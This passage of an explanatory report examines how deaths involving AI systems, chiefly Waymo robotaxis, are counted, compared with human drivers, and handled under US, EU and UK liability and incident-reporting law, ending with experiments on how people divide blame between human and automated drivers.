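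The people who run these databases mostly agree with these criticisms. Atherton and McGregor write that their database records public allegations without independently adjudicating them all, that it is not a census, and that a lack of records doesn't show that a country or industry is safe. They also warn against using its counts to compare safety without data on how much people use each system. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* measures news coverage and is accurately labelled an "automated media discourse monitor".

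This is a good answer to anyone who treats the number of incidents as a death toll, but it is less complete on causation. Before adding an entry, an editor has to decide whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, even if the evidence is someone else's allegation. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues concede that editors sometimes can't determine this, but argue that it shouldn't stop people from reporting incidents, since similar uncertainty hasn't stopped reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. After a fatal airline crash, though, investigators usually recover the flight recorders and examine the wreckage, while most deaths on the AI lists never get a comparable investigation.

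## Do fatality rates show whether self-driving cars are safer?

The lists of AI deaths don't measure how much the systems are used, but for cars, use can be measured in miles driven. Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes the mileage of its driverless taxis, so researchers can compare them with human drivers. They have found far fewer injuries per mile for Waymo's taxis. Deaths are so rare that the comparison of death rates is still inconclusive, and attributing one or two deaths differently changes the result.

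### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The current rules, set out in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply if the automation was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. They also apply if someone tried to switch the system on during that time, even if it did not engage.

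| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Partial automation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report | Report | 5 days |
| Any vehicle towed away | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

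These rules apply regardless of fault. A company must report a fatal crash if its car touched another road user, or if somebody alleges that the car's driving contributed to a collision between others. The person who died may have been in a different vehicle. The company must also report before it has verified the facts, even if it learned of the crash from a news story. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, and counting every crash in which a car was involved suits that purpose. If companies had to report only the crashes they caused, each would be judging its own fault.

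The 2025 amendment eased the reporting rules. It extended the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold and ended most duplicate reporting. Before the amendment, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A fall in reports after June 2025 would therefore not show that the cars had improved.

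Companies don't have to disclose how many miles their cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns against comparing companies by their number of reports, because a carmaker whose cars transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

### Three deaths involving Waymo cars

Late on 7 August 2026, an SUV hit a man who was crossing Maple Avenue in Dallas outside a crosswalk and threw him into a Waymo coming the other way. He died in hospital. Brad Templeton's *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (2026) gives the details released by the police and Waymo. The SUV was travelling at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Waymo, which was empty, was going 24 mph when it detected the man about 150 feet away, and had slowed to 5 mph when he hit its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault. Templeton, who once worked on the Google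 project that became Waymo, thinks a side contact at that speed is unlikely to have caused the fatal injuries.

Journalists described the pedestrian's contact with the Waymo in different ways. FOX 4, a local station, ran the story under two headlines, *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* and *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026). Axios Dallas (2026) wrote that an SUV and then a Waymo had struck him. Readers who saw only the first headline could reasonably think the Waymo had run him over.

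Templeton counts this as the third death involving a Waymo. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a fast-moving car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light and killed a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo was among the six vehicles struck, according to OODA Loop's *While Waymo not blamed in multi-car wreck, it's the first fatal collision*. In the second, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a driveway. The impact threw him into the next lane, where a hit-and-run driver killed him.

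| Death | Involvement | Was the Waymo a but-for cause? | Was the Waymo at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco passenger | 1 | Probably not | No |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | Probably | No, according to Templeton |
| Dallas pedestrian | 1 | Probably not | No, according to police |
| **Total** | **3** | **About 1** | **0** |

Reports of injuries raise the same problem. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, lists this as a Waymo "involved in a crash with" a cyclist. The register also describes a crash in Los Angeles that month, in which a car hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo (*A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). Waymo had to report that crash too. If the pedestrian had died, a count of deaths in crashes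 involving Waymos would have included that death, even though the collision that caused it happened before the Waymo was hit.

Statistics on human drivers include drivers who were not at fault, so a fair comparison can leave out these Waymo cases only if it leaves out blameless human drivers too. Suppose 100 crashes each involve two human-driven cars, with one driver at fault each time, so that 200 cars are involved but only 100 drivers are at fault. If researchers counted only a robotaxi fleet's at-fault crashes and compared them with all 200 human-driven cars, a fleet exactly as safe as the human drivers would look twice as safe.

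### Waymo compared with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, counts crashes by involvement for both Waymo vehicles and human drivers. It compares crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported human crashes on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo has since used the same methods to extend the comparison to 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

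In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read the reports filed with NHTSA and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22% of the total. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

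A fourth comparison comes closer to measuring fault because it counts liability claims, in which somebody seeks payment from the driver's side for damage or injury. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 88% in property damage claims and 92% in bodily injury claims.

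| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 85% (39% to 99%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% (about 85% to 99%) |
| IIHS | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% (about 60% to 76%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% (about 72% to 99%) |

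The last three intervals are estimates based on the number of events. They account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 95% reduction is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Two of the three are presumably the fatal San Francisco crash and the crash that killed the motorcyclist.

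Only the IIHS study was done without Waymo's participation, and even IIHS had to rely on the company's crash reports and mileage. Waymo could be fined heavily for failing to report a crash, and the police or a lawsuit would probably reveal a hidden injury, so missing crashes are unlikely to explain such large differences.

The human benchmarks are a weaker point. About a third of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this correction, and about 74% fewer without it. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, which are often more dangerous. It reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, whereas IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. These are different outcomes, but the weighting may explain part of the gap. In Austin,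 IIHS found a rate 4% higher than for humans, based on a small sample.

Some critics think the human average is too low a standard because it includes drunk, drowsy and speeding drivers. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". This is a fair objection to using the average as a target, but it doesn't weaken the finding that replacing an average driver would prevent injuries. Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed the objection by also comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

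Empty cars also complicate the comparison because they have no occupants to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injury. Waymo points out that it also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, an outcome that doesn't depend on whether its own car was occupied.

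Jang avoided the need for mileage data by comparing how often automated cars struck another vehicle in rear-end crashes with how often they were struck. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Automated cars were the striking vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck (ratio 0.121, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Abrupt braking could produce a similar pattern by causing other drivers to hit them, though Jang found no sign of this in the data. The companies' descriptions were a less reliable guide to which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes where the location of the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, a language model reading the company's description identified it as such only seven times.

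Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which a Waymo allegedly contributed to a collision without being touched, because police data on human drivers leave these out too. It would therefore not show whether robotaxis cause more of these crashes than people do, for example by stopping in odd places. The comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways. In November 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere after two traffic incidents prompted California regulators to intervene (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

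### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Suppose deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of having no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn). If a fleet has had no deaths and this chance is 5% or less, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below r. The number of miles needed is

n = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a threshold of about 275 million miles. The rate rose to about 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and had fallen back to about 1.1 by 2025. At a rate of 1.1, a fleet needs to drive 272 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, so it would have almost reached the threshold if there had been no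 deaths.

Each death attributed to the fleet raises the requirement. The table uses the 1.1 rate and a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

| Deaths attributed to the fleet | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Chance of this few deaths in 271.3 million miles if the fleet is only as safe as average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 5% |
| 1 | 431 million | 20% |
| 2 | 572 million | 43% |
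| 3 | 705 million | 65% |

Two of the three deaths happened before the end of June. All three rows cover the same cars and miles but count deaths differently. Counting only deaths that were Waymo's fault, as the first row does, suggests that its cars are very probably safer than average. The second row uses a but-for count, and the third uses an involvement count, under which the evidence is weak.

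Neither the first row nor the third is a fair comparison. The national rate is too high a benchmark for an at-fault count because it includes deaths for which no driver was at fault. It is too low for an involvement count because it counts each death once, while an involvement count includes the death once for every vehicle in the crash. Fatal crashes involve about 1.4 vehicles per death, so the matching benchmark is about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which lowers the 43% figure to roughly 20%. Adding the Dallas death and the roughly 20 million extra miles Waymo had probably driven by then raises it to about 35%.

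The national rate also includes rural roads, freeways and old cars, so Waymo advises against using it for comparison. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Its data combine several years of different software versions, so even a conclusive result would describe their average, and a new version could be safer or less safe.

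### Where the 94% figure came from

Before driverless cars had driven enough for their safety to be measured, supporters often based predictions of how many lives they would save on the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from a NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. In a 2015 summary, Santokh Singh reported that investigators had assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of cases, and to the vehicle, the environment or an unknown source in about 2% each.

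The critical reason was the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. It was often the last failure in a chain, and investigators assigned only one per crash. Singh wrote that it was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as a finding of fault. If a driver took a bend with a missing warning sign too fast, investigators could record the driver's speed as the critical reason, and the 94% figure would not reflect the missing sign.

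NHTSA and companies developing driverless cars nevertheless cited the figure as a reason to expect large safety gains. Jennifer Homendy of the NTSB criticised this use in 2022, arguing that it relieved everyone except the driver of responsibility. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, similarly criticises the NTSB itself for naming Vasquez as the probable cause of the Tempe crash even though it had described how predictable her loss of attention was.

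The prediction also assumes that software would avoid every human error and make none of its own. In 2020, IIHS researchers used the same survey to estimate that automated cars would prevent only about a third of the crashes if their only advantages over people were seeing better and never being drunk or drowsy. To prevent most of the others, they would also have to drive more cautiously, for example by keeping to speed limits even when passengers were in a hurry.

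A simulation published by Waymo in 2021 comes closer to answering the but-for question. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation included only crashes that human drivers had been in, so it could not test for new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

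## When does the law make a company answer for a death or report it?

A company whose cars drive more safely than the average person can still owe damages for a particular death, because courts judge the product or conduct behind that death rather than the fleet's overall record. It may also have to report deaths for which it owes nothing.

### Negligence and defects in American law

In the United States, a bereaved family can usually sue a manufacturer for negligence, strict product liability or both. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless. Strict liability applies even to a careful company, but the family must show that the product was defective. Under either claim, the carelessness or defect must be a but-for cause of the death, meaning that the death would not have happened without it, and must also meet the vaguer requirement of proximate cause.

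In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A party is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars with partial automation and could fit each with a $100 camera to check that the driver is watching the road. The cameras would prevent two deaths over the cars' lifetimes, and a court would value each death at $10 million. For each car, B is $100 and P × L is 2/100,000 × $10 million, or $200, so the company is negligent if it leaves the camera out. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and before the first crash a company may have little idea what P is.

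Under strict liability, the easiest defect to prove is a manufacturing defect, such as a loose sensor, because the car doesn't match its own design. Winning is harder when the product worked as designed. For example, the automatic brake in the invented crash might have failed to engage for the pedestrian because its engineers had designed it to detect people only in daylight. American states use two main tests to decide whether such a design is defective.

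Under the consumer expectations test, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Advertising matters because a name like "Autopilot" can raise expectations that the manufacturer then tries to lower in the manual. The test works less well for new technology, because people may have no settled expectations of it. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger without excessive expense or other drawbacks. The pedestrian's family might propose an infrared sensor, and the jury would weigh the lives it could save against its price and any extra false alarms.

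Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed the consumer expectations test in 2015 and refused to make plaintiffs prove that a better design existed. California allows either that test or one that weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Under the second test, if the family shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The risk-utility test is difficult to apply to machine-learning systems. Engineers could retrain an image recognition system to detect the pedestrian it missed, but it might then miss others. A fair comparison of the two versions would use their overall error rates, and the victim's family would need the company's test data to make it.

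A company can also be liable for failing to warn users of a foreseeable danger. The family must show that a better warning would have changed what the user did, though many states presume that people heed warnings. Even if the company gave a good warning, it may still be liable if it could reasonably have removed the danger by changing the design.

American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although Megan Garcia's claims about the design of Character.AI survived an early ruling.

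Even if a jury finds a company at fault for a death, the family may recover little or nothing if the victim was also at fault. Suppose a driver using partial automation dies, and a jury assigns him 67% of the fault and the carmaker 33%. His family would recover 33% of the damages in California but nothing in Florida under a law passed in March 2023, because he was more than half at fault. The victims in Benavides were bystanders, so a rule like this would not have affected them. Florida also generally limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the damages, whereas some states let a family collect the whole award from one defendant.

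### Why juries don't hear the probable cause

Jurors dividing fault after a crash are not supposed to learn what the NTSB concluded. Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB accident report may be "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". Federal law has included some version of this rule since the 1930s.

One reason for keeping the NTSB's probable cause out of civil trials is that witnesses and companies may tell investigators less if their answers could be used against them in a lawsuit. Another is that jurors might treat the probable cause as the official answer, although the NTSB doesn't apply the legal tests for liability and lawyers can't cross-examine its members about their opinion. Access to the investigation is also unequal. Manufacturers regularly take part in aviation investigations and comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely can,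 according to AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*.

The ban doesn't cover the underlying facts, but it is unclear whether they can be taken from the report itself. According to Cranfill Sumner's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*, courts will admit, at most, the factual parts of a report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a stricter ruling, in which a court in Washington State excluded an NTSB report and parts of an expert's statement based on it, despite the argument that factual information from an investigation is admissible. A careful lawyer would therefore get the original crash data and have an expert analyse it without relying on the report.

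The rule that keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits can help either side. After a 1989 airliner crash in Iowa, victims and their families wanted to use the NTSB's report to support their claims, including those for punitive damages. General Electric and United Airlines asked the court to exclude it (Northern District of Illinois' *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991)). In a lawsuit over the BlueCruise crashes, the families could not quote the NTSB's criticism of Ford's driver-monitoring camera, and Ford could not quote the statements of probable cause, which begin with the drivers.

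### Europe's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under the original wording, neither law would have covered products first sold on that day, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

The directive defines software as a product, whether it follows fixed rules or learns, and exempts only free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Under its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start), companies that develop AI systems are manufacturers, but information is not a product. A chatbot company could therefore argue that harmful advice is information, and a family could reply that the software that produced it was defective.

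A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, whether it can keep learning after sale and, if it is meant to prevent harm, as an emergency brake is, whether it failed to do so. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by software updates, or by a lack of necessary safety updates, as long as the software is within their control.

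The biggest change is in how families can prove their case. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

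If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would help claimants most when the company holds the evidence. If they had applied to the Key Largo crash, Tesla would have risked a presumption of defect by withholding the car's data. The rules would help much less with the hypothetical denials of care that raised the risk of death from 10% to 12%. The chance that a denial caused a particular death would be 17%, which is not "likely" even if the software is complex.

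European judges had already moved in this direction. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that courts could treat a pacemaker as defective if its product group had an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. The same reasoning could apply to a machine-learning system with a high error rate, even if nobody can explain its individual mistakes.

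Unlike Florida law, the directive also requires a manufacturer to pay full compensation when a defect and someone else's conduct together cause a death, though the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that person under national law. George McGee's 67% share of the fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims in Key Largo. But the directive provides only for compensation, so it would not have covered the $200 million in punitive damages. A court can reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was at fault, and in a chatbot case it would have to decide whether a suicide counts as fault.

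An organisation that only uses another company's AI system is generally not liable under the directive, though one that develops a system for its own use counts as a manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against users. Under some conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family suing a hospital for relying carelessly on another company's program must therefore prove its case under national rules.

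### Britain moves responsibility out of the driving seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses who is responsible for the driving when a car drives itself, which product law leaves open. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The safety principles under the Act must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the human average used in most Waymo comparisons.

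Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors generally can't charge this person with offences, such as dangerous driving or running a red light, that happen while the system is driving. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car signals them to and gives enough warning. A licensed operator oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge.

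Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, but the company does not simply take on the driver's criminal liability. It commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information, and the penalties are heavier if this contributes to a death.

A separate 2018 law covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim's family doesn't have to wait for a court to decide whether the software or the person in the seat was at fault.

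This arrangement should prevent some moral crumple zones, but only for authorised vehicles. A driver using partial automation is still legally the driver, so the Act would not have protected McGee, or a safety driver like Rafaela Vasquez. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The government has been planning to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

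### Which deaths must companies report?

The EU's AI Act broadly defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or certain other harms. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a doctor acts on it (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Under that reading, a death must still be reported if a human decision came between the software's output and the death. Companies have criticised many of the definition's terms as vague (DLA Piper, 2025).

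The current text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than 10 days after it or the organisation using the system learns of the incident. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that cars and civil aviation fall under separate legislation and that the Act doesn't apply to exclusively military systems. Makers of medical devices report deaths under medical device rules instead. The duty would therefore not have covered the Tempe crash, the 737 MAX crashes or the Minab strike, even if they had happened in Europe. It could cover a death after a public authority used AI to refuse somebody benefits.

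The duty also doesn't apply yet. After amendments in July 2026, it will apply to listed uses such as benefit decisions from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

A separate reporting duty already applies to companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which the EU classes as posing systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice gives them 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

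California and New York are mainly concerned with catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A death can make an event reportable in three ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury;
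- a loss of control of the model causes death or injury; or
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.

A single death is enough for the first two. A catastrophic risk is one in which the model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act like murder.

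New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. When legislators first passed it in June 2025, its threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, McKay reports in *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions almost word for word but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Under both states' laws, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

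To compare these laws, suppose the invented pedestrian died in a slightly different crash. The car had a Level 3 automated driving system, so the person in the driving seat was allowed to look at a phone. The system used a general-purpose model from a large AI company to recognise objects, and the model misclassified the pedestrian as a shadow.

| Law | Test that matters here | Who must report the death? | Deadline |
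|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order (US) | System on within 30 seconds of the crash | The carmaker | 5 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Directly or indirectly leads to" death | Nobody, because cars are under separate rules | 10 days where it applies |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Directly or indirectly leads to" death | The AI company, if its model is classed as posing systemic risk | 10 days under the code |
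| California's SB 53 | Loss of control "causing" death | Probably nobody | 15 days where it applies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Loss of control "causing" death | Probably nobody | 72 hours where it applies |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Set by regulations | The authorised company, if regulations require it | Set by regulations |

The two American state results are uncertain because neither law defines "loss of control". A model that fails to recognise a pedestrian has made a mistake, but its developer hasn't obviously lost control of it. The same would be true of most chatbot conversations that end in a suicide. Because the 50-person threshold applies to a single incident, hundreds of separate suicides would not count as a catastrophe under either law. This makes sense for laws aimed at sudden disasters, but the public will learn little from them about the deaths that families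 are already suing over.

The public won't see individual reports in either state, because both exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. California must start producing these in 2027 and New York in 2028. A report isn't an admission of liability. The California State Senate says SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. New York's law gives victims no right to sue over violations and preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original maximums, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

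### Do large awards make technology safer?

The main argument for making manufacturers pay is that they control the design. A driver can't add a monitoring camera to a car or limit where its automation works. If manufacturers have to pay for deaths that a better design would have prevented, they may find it cheaper to improve the design.

Comparative fault can weaken this incentive. In the earlier camera example, the company could spend $10 million on cameras to prevent two deaths, together valued at $20 million. If juries assign it 33% of the fault, it pays only $6.6 million in compensation and saves $3.4 million by leaving the cameras out. If the victims were bystanders, the EU's rule on third parties would make it pay the full $20 million, and the cameras would be worth fitting. Punitive damages can also restore the incentive, but they may make a company pay more than the total harm. The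 judgment against Tesla in Benavides is nearly 1.9 times the total harm the jury found, including McGee's share.

Critics worry that costs like these will delay technology that saves lives. *Who Is Liable When AI Kills?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that uncertain rules and expensive lawsuits discourage companies from developing AI and people from adopting it. It also argues that liability too often falls on the driver or doctor using a system, so it doesn't support protecting manufacturers completely. It proposes that insurers test new algorithms, specialist courts hear some cases, and federal standards replace some forms of liability.

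The article has no data on innovation, but economists have studied other industries. In 1993 Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more spending on research, except when the costs were very high, when they were associated with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later studied medical implants. Around 1990, legal risk rose sharply for the American companies that supplied plastics for implants, and innovation in implants fell substantially, although these suppliers didn't make the implants themselves. Something similar could happen with AI, because a company that sells a general-purpose model for a small fee could face lawsuits over many products it didn't design.

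How much liability slows a safer technology depends on how much safer it is. Swiss Re and Waymo found a 92% reduction in injury claims, so each claim against Waymo could cost about 12 times as much as one against a human driver before Waymo's total bill exceeded that of human drivers. A car that was only 10% safer would lose its advantage if each claim against its maker cost over about 11% more. The critics' argument is strongest for such a car, since a 10% reduction in American road deaths would save more than 3,000 lives a year. It is less persuasive as a defence of partial automation, because IIHS reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes.

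Federal standards would make costs more predictable, but if meeting them protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have less reason to fix dangers the standards missed, such as MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

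## Do people blame the human or the machine?

Liability gives a carmaker less reason to improve its design if jurors put most of the fault on drivers. Psychologists have studied how people divide blame by having them read short invented stories, called vignettes, and rate how much each party is to blame. In some experiments people blamed the machine less than the human, and in others they blamed it more. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

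### Two drivers and one pedestrian

The best-known experiments appeared first as a preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), and in 2020 as a journal article, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Every story used in the experiments described a car killing a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver and a secondary driver, who was supposed to step in if the primary driver made a mistake. Each could be a human or a machine. A machine with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a human with a machine backup resembles a safety system that can override the driver.

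The researchers also varied whether only the secondary driver made a mistake or both drivers did. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, on scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together.

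When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's blame rating by 64 points, while being human raised it by only 2. When both drivers erred, people blamed the human more in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied widely.

| Study | Participants | Story | Human's rating minus machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
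| 1 | 786 | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Plain description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | The car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The gap arose mainly because participants rated the machine lower when it shared the car with a human. In the first study, machines averaged 68 when both drivers were machines, 57 when a machine drove with a human backup, and 53 when the machine was the backup. In the second study, a machine driving alone averaged 76. Participants rated the human and machine drivers as about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't seem to explain the gap.

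### Would juries go easy on carmakers?

Awad and colleagues expected juries to be "biased to absolve the car manufacturer of blame" when both the driver and the car had made mistakes. Carmakers would then feel too little pressure to improve their designs, and federal rules might be needed to make them do so. They pointed to the years before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on drivers' errors and manufacturers had little reason to build cars that protected their occupants.

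The data support the weaker claim that people blame the machine slightly less than the human, but still blame it substantially. The fifth study is the best guide to public opinion because its sample was large and representative. It also found the smallest gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 4 points. Participants gave the machine about 66 out of 100 and the human about 69.

Jurors have to divide fault into shares, which these participants didn't do. Converting their average ratings into shares that add up to 100% gives the machine about 44% in the first study and 49% in the fifth. The Benavides jury gave Tesla 33%. The conversion is crude, because someone who rates both drivers at 90 hasn't divided the blame between them, but the results give no reason to expect jurors to clear a carmaker of fault.

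It may also be partly reasonable to blame the machine less when it shares the car with a human driver. If both drivers are machines, the same company is probably responsible for both mistakes, but if one is human, the company is responsible for only one. This doesn't explain why people blame the human more for an equal mistake, though the special weight they give to voluntary human acts might.

### Experiments that found the opposite

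Peng Liu and Yong Du also studied cars in which a human supervises the automation, but found a bias against the machine, which they call "blame attribution asymmetry". The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) summarises their experiments. When the automation caused the crash, participants assigned more blame to it and its manufacturer than they assigned when a human driver caused the crash. They also thought the victim deserved more compensation and judged the crash more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed. Liu and his colleagues suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings, such as anger, which increase blame.

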